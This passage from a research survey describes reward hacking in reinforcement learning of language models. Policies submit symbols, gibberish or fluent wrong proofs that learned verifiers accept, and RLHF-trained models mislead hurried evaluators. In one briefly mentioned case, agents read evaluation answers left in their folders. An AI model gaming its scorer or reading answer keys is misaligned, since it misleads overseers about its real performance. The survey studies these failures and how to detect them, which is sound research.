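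To detect hacking, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint against the known solutions. If the verifier works, its rewards should agree with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was a good check because its judgments matched those of two human annotators almost perfectly on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

One of the verifiers was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned for the task. On answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct ones it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training steps, however, the rewards it gave surged while GPT-4o's fell steeply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was submitting single symbols or long runs of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as equivalent to the solution.

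| Reward | Competition mathematics | Second mathematics set | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| Rule alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| Rule and ordinary 1.5B model | 57.3% | – | – |
| Rule and general-verifier (1.5B) | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Rule and the team's fine-tuned verifier (1.5B) | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The two mathematics columns give the average over six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show the later collapse. Even at its best checkpoint, the fine-tuned verifier did worse than the rule alone on the second set. In science, the policy trained with it was no better than before training.

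Training did not exploit the rule, the ordinary model, the publicly available general-verifier or xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. With xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang, Zeng and colleagues recommend verifiers of this kind because text that a verifier writes before its verdict gives an answer more opportunity to mislead it. Their tests with artificial exploits support this, as xVerify accepted almost none of them.

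In the same tests, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted contentless symbols 23.6% of the time, not much less than the 29.5% of its fine-tuned version, yet only the fine-tuned one broke down in training. The researchers suspected this was because their policies were too weak to find the ordinary model's flaws.

### Which flaw the policy finds

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains more specifically that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy writes it and the scorer accepts it. The paper multiplies these two probabilities and the number of answers per step to get the exploit's exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per step at the start of training. If a policy writes an exploit in 2% of its answers, the scorer accepts it 60% of the time and a step has 256 answers, the exposure is about 3.1.

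To test this, they had to make exploits more common, because only 19 of 174,760 answers from their 1.5-billion-parameter policy used any of 14 known kinds. They mixed examples of exploits into the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates and then ran GRPO with seven judges. The policy took up an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it took up was always the one with the highest exposure. Ranking exploits by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first one in 6 of those 12 runs, and ranking them by the policy's tendency to write them identified it in only 2. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 spread in these runs. In three further runs with only two planted exploits, however, the exploit with the higher starting exposure spread first, but by step 300 it had been replaced by the other (starting exposure 0.89 to 1.46), which the judge accepted more often.

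On hard questions, policies that started out identical exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the model it was fine-tuned from in one. This difference is partly explained by how often each verifier accepted simple exploits. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the simplest on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

All the exploitation occurred on hard questions. GRPO's normalisation gives a rewarded answer an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one rewarded in a group of eight, but 0.58 if six are rewarded. An empty answer that the judge accepts therefore gets the largest advantage on questions where honest attempts nearly always fail.

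The runs without planted examples showed no hacking within 300 steps, so the study doesn't show how quickly exploits emerge naturally. The scale of training probably matters. At the natural rate of 19 exploits in 174,760 answers, training with 256 answers per step would produce one about every 36 steps. With the 8,192 answers per step that Huang, Zeng and colleagues used, each step would contain nearly one on average if the policy produced exploits at the same rate.

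### Wrong answers that look right

Outputs that exploit a scorer can still make sense. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen policies on school mathematics against judges that were not given the correct answer. The table shows the results for three judges from the same family and for the answer key as the reward.

| Reward | Wrong answers accepted, 0.5B policy | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5B policy | Accuracy, 1.5B policy |
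|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B judge | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B judge | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | – | 33% → 32% | – | 61% → 65% |

The arrows run from the start of training to about step 150. By then the smallest judge accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, so its Youden index $J$ could be at most 0.01. The wrong answers it accepted were fluent solutions. In one that even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

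No judge in the study raised average test accuracy by more than four points at any time. Training with the answer key did better for the larger policy, with a gain of 5.4 points on a larger test. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judges did not cause its failure to improve, though the weaker ones did make it worse. Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training tended to show a smaller eventual rise in false acceptances (correlation −0.69).

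### A habit that spread through ChatGPT

One harmless but well-documented case comes from ChatGPT. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to training for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could choose. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

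The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes these mentions nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. Training also spread the habit beyond the setting where it was rewarded. As creature words became more common in samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by almost the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. Its models had written some of that data, so later models could learn by imitation a habit that earlier training had rewarded.

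OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the habit more strongly than its predecessor, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress mentions of the creatures.

The episode shows how a scorer's quirk can spread, but it isn't evidence of lost accuracy, because the reward rated style. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model or rule computed the reward. The flattery that followed the GPT-4o update was a more serious side effect of rewarding what users like.

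Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, demonstrate reward hacking on yes-or-no legal questions, but their reward was a hand-written formula rather than a learned scorer. It counted citations, legal terms and words. During training, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. The policy wrote until it reached the length limit, and the share of responses with a properly stated answer fell from 90% to 11%, which accounts for the whole loss in accuracy. Anyone could have seen this flaw by reading the formula before training.

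### Staying close to the starting model

The oldest remedy is a stronger KL penalty. The starting model writes the empty answer once in 10,000 times. If the policy comes to write it every time, the natural logarithm of the probability ratio is 9.2. With DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is only 0.009, against a reward of 1. A coefficient of 0.1 raises the penalty to 0.92, which removes most of the benefit of the exploit. But a correct method that the starting model used equally rarely would receive the same penalty, so a stronger penalty also discourages the new methods that training is supposed to find.

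It also does not prevent exploits that are close to the starting model's normal behaviour. Wang's fluent wrong solutions look like ordinary attempts, so a policy can produce more of them without moving far from the starting model.

When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the policy settled at a shorter distance from its starting point, much as it would have if training had stopped earlier. At any given distance, the stronger penalty raised the scorer's rating without measurably improving the gold reward, though they caution that this result may depend on their training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that restricting the policy to a smaller region still leaves it maximising a flawed reward.

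Huang, Zeng and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Wang all trained without a penalty, so their experiments can't show how much hacking a penalty would have prevented. Sahoo and Shenk used one with a coefficient of 0.02, and their policy still collapsed.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three ways of applying the penalty: keeping its coefficient fixed, shrinking the coefficient during training, and periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. Shrinking the coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed, and replacing the reference model worked best. The paper's explanation is that each replacement keeps the policy near a region where the scorer has already proved reliable. Replacement helps only if the policy hasn't already begun to exploit the scorer, since otherwise the penalty would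 hold the policy close to a reference model that exploits it too.

### Stopping in time

Early stopping limits the decline after the peak, but it can't raise the peak. In the first mathematics experiment, the best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned verifier reached 55.6%, while training with a less accurate but more robust verifier led to 57.3%. With Wang's weakest judge, stopping in time would have left the policy little more accurate than it was at the start.

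The developer also can't tell from the scorer's ratings alone when the peak has passed. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o and the known solutions to identify it. Without an answer key, a developer can look for indirect signs such as a sudden jump in reward, though in Wang's experiments the judges' acceptance rates just kept rising. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when an automatic detector flagged hacking. The resulting policy beat one trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

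The first sign of hacking can be too early to stop training. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the policy's accuracy on its training questions peaked after false acceptances had already risen substantially. However, much of that late gain came from the policy settling on its most likely answers rather than becoming able to solve new problems.

### Updating the scorer during training

Another approach is to keep correcting the scorer as the policy changes, because blocking individual exploits is not enough. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one exploit, the policy switched to another in all four runs.

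Retraining the reward model on fresh labels helps more. Under the 2022 law, using a new reward model for each of $k$ equal parts of a run adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward. With the earlier coefficients, the gain from a single reward model falls back to zero at $d = 7.39$, but replacing the model once, halfway through, would leave a gain of 2.56 at that distance. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each part add up. Gao and colleagues derived the formula without testing it, and they expected it to fail for large $k$. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues cites later experiments in which repeated retraining did slow overoptimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

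New labels are expensive, so several methods try to avoid them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the scorer on the old comparisons but gives more weight to answers the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chat. It can't correct how the scorer rates a new kind of answer, because the old data contains no examples of it to reweight.

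For mathematics, *Cooper* (2025) updated the policy and the reward model together. With a frozen reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward rose to nearly 1. With joint updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. Joint updates therefore prevented the collapse, but the policy ended barely more accurate than it had been with the frozen reward model before the fall.

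*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that keeps updating the scorer during training. R2M gives the scorer access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. After each policy update, it pairs the highest-scoring answer in each group with the lowest-scoring one and trains the scorer on these pairs, treating the first as preferred. It adjusts only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, so it adds little computation.

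With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained by GRPO, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6%. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states gave a win rate of 32.0%. After training, the scorer agreed with 78.6% of held-out preferences, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

However, R2M takes its labels from its own scores. If the policy in the ice example learns to present the air-bubble theory so well that it gets the highest score in its group, R2M labels that answer as preferred and strengthens the mistake. The hidden states may help the scorer generalise better from its earlier training, but it gets no outside information that the theory is false. The experiments measured success by preference on chat and summaries, so they don't show whether the method would prevent a policy from exploiting a scorer of correctness.

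## Whether a learned rater can stand in for the truth

Ground truth is the fact that a reward is meant to capture, here whether an answer is correct. A proxy is any measurement used in its place, such as a scorer's rating or a quick human verdict. An independent check is a measurement that training did not reward and that errs for different reasons than the scorer does. If a scorer accepts the theory that ice floats because of trapped air, a second language model may accept it for the same reasons. An independent check is to boil the air out of the water before freezing it. The ice still floats, so trapped air can't be the reason.

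The case for letting a scorer replace the answer key rests on four premises:

1. The labels from which the scorer learned track the truth.
2. The scorer agrees with such labels on answers it has not seen before.
3. It continues to agree with them on the policy's own answers while training changes the policy.
4. Something other than the scorer measures whether training worked.

### Labels from people in a hurry

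People can approve wrong answers, and a scorer that imitates their verdicts will learn to do the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people approved wrong answers from a model before and after it was trained by reinforcement learning. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled which answer was correct. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test. There were 34 tests per program on average.

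The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using stand-ins for human approval as the reward. For the passages, they used two reward models, one trained to predict people's verdicts on such arguments and the other trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This was close to how people checked programs, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

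Forty-five evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes to assess an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to assess a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written each answer.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
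|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preference model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the reward model built for the task, evaluators chose the wrong one of two answers more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors didn't come from less effort. The trained models' answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer self-contradictions. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, correctness rose and wrong answers misled people far less often.

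*Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* (Fluri, Chandna and Carroll, 2025), a later post on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on the results for passages. The critics inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy was given just the beginning of each passage, and according to GPT-4o, about 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a policy can learn only to make its answers sound right. When the critics ran the original code, the policy gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

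They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy with a context window long enough to fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. The ICLR 2026 blog version of the critique reports that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

Wen and colleagues replied that shortening inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable way to simulate hurried supervision, but it doesn't explain why the policy didn't see the passage either. The original paper presented its setup as standard and did not mention either restriction.

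The critique also has gaps. Its summary attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Yet when Fluri and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the hacking did not return. The newer policy or the different prompts must account for part of the change. They reran only the setting with the general preference model, and they did not repeat the human study. The objection applies less to the programming result, because only about a third of the problem descriptions had text missing, but the reward in that task came from tests and not from a learned scorer.

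Before reinforcement learning, the evaluators already accepted more than 40% of the wrong arguments and about 30% of the wrong programs, and the dispute does not concern these error rates. A reward model that reproduced their verdicts perfectly would make the same mistakes.

Experts make better labels, but they also miss errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reviewed olympiad proofs that experts had marked fully correct but a model had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine pointed to a critical error that the experts had overlooked, nine to a minor one, and two made no sense. Of 20 rejections by a much smaller Qwen model, 18 made no sense. A strong scorer can thus be more accurate than its labels, but a developer won't know this until somebody examines the disagreements.

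### Agreement on test data

Suppose that 90% of the labels are right and that the scorer agrees with 90% of all the labels. The scorer's true accuracy could then be anywhere from 80%, if every disagreement is with a correct label, to 100%, if every disagreement corrects a wrong one.

The measured agreement also depends on the sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. If the 54 included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

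A scorer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 machine-written proofs in university mathematics, each with an expert's analysis. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, which gives a Youden index $J$ of 0.52. When a rejection counted only if its reasons also matched the expert's, the rejection rate for invalid proofs fell to 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones, for a $J$ of 0.34.

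Even the strongest models tested would have rewarded at least a quarter of the invalid proofs, and this is the kind of task where developers most need a learned scorer.

### Agreement while the policy changes

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* found that a scorer without the answers trained a model in mathematics about as well as the answer key did. It also tested the scorer during training by recording whether each of the policy's answers matched the key, without letting this affect the reward. Over the 25,600 answers in a run, the scorer's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge on the same base model. The scorer rated a random right answer above a random wrong one 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the judge.

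The researchers did not recalibrate the scorer or the ordinary judge during training. Throughout the 100 steps, the scorer's average rating stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and the ordinary judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. If the policy had been exploiting either of them, its ratings would have risen relative to the true accuracy.

Calibration was worse in the separate run on hard problems, with an error of 0.11 and an average probability of 0.28 where only 17% of the answers were right. A change in the share of right answers can cause such an error by itself. Let $q$ be a score that was calibrated on a sample in which a share $b$ of the answers was right. If the share is $b'$ in a new sample, and right and wrong answers each receive the same range of scores as before, the correct probability $q'$ follows from Bayes' rule:

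$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

In the calibration sample, 36% of the answers were right. When 17% are right, the last factor in the formula is 0.36, so an answer with a score of 0.5 should have only a 0.27 probability of being right. By the same formula, scores should be too low when the policy is right more than 36% of the time. That fits the main run, where the scores were slightly too low and the untrained policy already solved 72% of comparable test problems.

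On the hard problems, the scorer was not only too generous on average but also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A right answer outscored a wrong one 89% of the time, down from 95.6%. The share of right answers cannot explain this drop, because it has no effect on that rate.

A weaker ability to tell right answers from wrong ones harms GRPO more than scores that are uniformly too high, whereas a gate with a fixed threshold would be harmed by both. At a threshold of 0.5, the scorer recognised 65% of the right answers in the hard run and accepted 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, so $J$ was still about 0.55. The researchers propose recalibrating the scorer on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. They have not tried this, but the same number of labels reduced the scorer's calibration error on computer programs from 0.142 to 0.090.

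These two runs lasted 100 and 50 steps. The policy that learned to submit meaningless symbols to a fine-tuned verifier did so only after about 450 steps, so a short run without hacking is weak evidence that a longer run would avoid it.

Other scorers diverged from the truth sooner. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer and ran a rule-based check on every attempt. When CUAJudge was the scorer, the share of attempts it passed rose by 30.1 percentage points in 75 steps, but the share that passed the rule-based check rose by only 5.1. A developer relying on CUAJudge alone would have overestimated the improvement by 25 points. With SeekJudge, the scorer introduced in the paper, the share had risen by 13.7 points by the end, and the rule-based check confirmed 9.5 of those points.

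### Who graded DeepSeekMath-V2

A training run can look successful just because the model that supplied the reward also grades the results. *DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a policy to write proofs and rewards it partly for assessing them accurately. The paper reports some results graded by its own reward model and others graded independently.

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems, compared with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 8 analyses |
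| 31 shortlisted olympiad problems, with repeated revision | DeepSeek's verifier, majority of 32 analyses |
| Quality of the verifier's analyses, 0.85 → 0.96 | DeepSeek's meta-verifier |
| Three competitions: IMO 2025, CMO 2024, Putnam 2024 | mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | mathematicians, following the benchmark's guidelines |

The comparison on the 91 in-house problems favours DeepSeek because its policy was trained to score well with this verifier and the other two models were not. The rise from 0.85 to 0.96 has a similar weakness, because the verifier was trained on the meta-verifier's grades.

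The mathematicians' grades are much stronger evidence. The mathematicians confirmed complete solutions to five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from China's national olympiad and 11 of 12 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. According to Shao and colleagues, the solutions to these problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the unsolved problems the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. On these competition problems, the model's judgment was a good guide to whether its proofs were correct.

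The mathematicians worked for DeepSeek, though, and they saw only the highest-scoring proof of each problem. To find it, the system began with 64 candidate proofs, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The grades therefore measure how well the policy and scorer do together using a lot of computation. They don't show how often the policy is right in one attempt, or how well it would have done with a different reward.

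DeepSeek also used the verifier to label its own training data. As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find and human labelling took longer, so the researchers automated the labelling.

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks the report several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this step, the proof receives that score.
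4. If no reported fault survives, the proof receives full marks. Unclear cases go to a human expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they do not quantify the agreement.

### What repeated checking adds

Repeated checking works because a single pass often overlooks an error that another pass will find. If each pass has a probability $d$ of finding the error in a flawed proof, and the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ passes finds it is

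$$1-(1-d)^n$$

With $d = 0.2$, at least one of eight passes detects the error 83% of the time. A majority vote would detect it only 1% of the time, because at least five of the eight passes would have to detect it.

Huang, Tang and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. Extra passes hardly improved majority voting, but they kept improving a rule that rejected a proof as soon as any pass found a flaw. Their most efficient version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini, it raised the share of invalid olympiad proofs rejected from about 66% to 82%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%. DeepSeek took the strict approach when labelling proofs and when deciding to end a search. It used majority votes for the 91 in-house problems and the 31 shortlisted ones, which is another reason to treat those results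 with caution.

Requiring a proof to clear every verification pass also rejects more valid proofs. If each pass wrongly reports a fault in 2% of valid proofs, only 27% of valid proofs clear 64 independent passes. Meta-verification, the second step of DeepSeek's procedure, can reduce this loss. If it dismisses nine out of ten false reports, 88% of valid proofs clear all 64 passes. Shao and colleagues also point out that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

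Neither method catches an error that every pass misses. Meta-verification checks only the faults that some pass has reported, so it doesn't check a flawed proof that every pass approved. If the verifier can't detect the errors in 5% of flawed proofs, those proofs receive full marks however many passes are run. They then enter the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept more like them.

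The proof checker that Kong and colleagues built for their benchmark, published in July 2026, accepts a proof only if all eight passes accept it. Compared with a single pass, this raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. It removed only about a third of the false acceptances, and 15.0% of invalid proofs still passed. If the passes had been independent and all proofs equally hard to judge, only about 19% of valid proofs and fewer than one in 100,000 invalid ones would have passed all eight. The verdict evidently depends far more on the proof than on random variation between passes. The test used just 94 proofs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

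Training on expert labels helped this checker much more than repetition did. The model it started from rejected 51.6% of the invalid proofs. Training with about 2,000 expert annotations, rewards for giving sound reasons, and repaired proofs raised this to 77.0%.

Adding a different model to the panel helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and a much weaker model accepted 251, but for both models well over four fifths of the missed errors were gaps in the reasoning or structure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured the overlap in errors directly. The researchers took 84 ratings on which one model was confident but wrong, and asked three language models to rate the same items. The language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3%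 expected if the errors had been independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that correlated errors reduced a panel of nine model judges to the equivalent of about two independent votes.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy itself is the rubric-guided judge for tasks that are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning trains one network both to write answers and to rate them, so a training step changes the judge along with the policy.

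*DeepSeek-V4* gives two reasons. The judge can use all of the policy's reasoning ability, which DeepSeek says makes its scores highly robust. And unlike a conventional reward model, which needs a great many human annotations, the judge needs only a small, varied set because it can apply its own reasoning to new kinds of task.

There is some support for the first reason, though skill at answering carries over to judging only in part. Kong and colleagues tested models on both writing and judging proofs for the same set of doctoral-level problems. The models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78 across eleven models). But writing ability hardly predicted overall quality as a judge (0.21), partly because the strongest writer rejected many valid proofs over trivial issues. GPT-5.5 seldom left structural gaps in its own proofs but often overlooked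 them in others.

The objection to using the policy as its own judge is that the developer loses an independent check on the answer. A policy that has learned the air-bubble theory will write it down and then, as judge, approve it. A separate scorer might not make the same mistake. Joint training could also shift the judge's standards towards whatever the policy has begun to write, so that both change together without any visible disagreement.

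*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an experiment in which one 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was both policy and judge on school mathematics, without reference answers. In three of five runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. In those runs, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers at the start and 75% to 82% at the end. The other two runs showed no such rise. The false acceptance rate of a small Qwen model that played no part in training also rose, from 35% to more than 60%, on answers from two of the affected runs. If the developer had used it as a second judge, it would have confirmed much of the false progress.

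Self-judgment can also improve during training. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent identified its own faulty steps, and the accuracy of these judgments, as assessed by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over the first 50 training steps. But the self-judgment had only a small weight in the reward, and a separate reward for the task's outcome kept the training based on actual results.

DeepSeek-V4 falls between these two experiments. Its judge learns from rubrics and some human annotations, which the Gemma judge lacked, but on hard-to-verify tasks it has no outcome reward like the one in *StraTA*. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* points out that DeepSeek does not report whether the judge's scores are calibrated. DeepSeek's account of the method also does not compare the judge with a separate one of equal ability. That comparison would settle how much a separate judge adds.

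### Checks that work without an answer key

Without an answer key, the most general check is to have experts mark a sample of the policy's answers, including some from late in training. An audit before training can weed out bad scorers, but it can't cover answers that the policy hasn't yet produced. Marking answers that the scorer accepted is the best use of the experts' time, because training reinforces those answers. With 100 of them, the 95% margin of error on the share that are wrong is at most about 10 percentage points, and with 400 it is about 5. The experts need enough time and access to the sources, and they shouldn't know the score. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators had three minutes, while the people who determined the correct answers had no time limit.

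Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they know, and record whether the policy gets them right without counting the result in the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* and *SeekJudge* both did this. If the scorer begins to overrate the policy on the known questions, it is probably overrating it on the others too. Accurate scores on the known questions are weaker evidence of accuracy on the others, because questions with short, checkable answers may be easier to judge. Developers also need to keep the known answers where the policy can't read them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes early experiments in which agents with file access worked in folders that still held the results of earlier evaluations, and some read the answers there.

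In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean provides a stricter check. It verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, so persuasive prose cannot affect the result. Systems that write such proofs already existed when DeepSeek trained its verifier, and one of them, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems of the 2025 olympiad. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

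Most health advice and research plans can't be formally proved correct, and questions with known answers test only part of their quality. The remaining checks are expert review and real outcomes. For example, a developer can carry out some of the proposed experiments and see whether they work. Experiments are too slow and expensive to provide the reward for millions of answers, but a few dozen could show whether the plans the reward model scored highly succeed more often than those it scored low.
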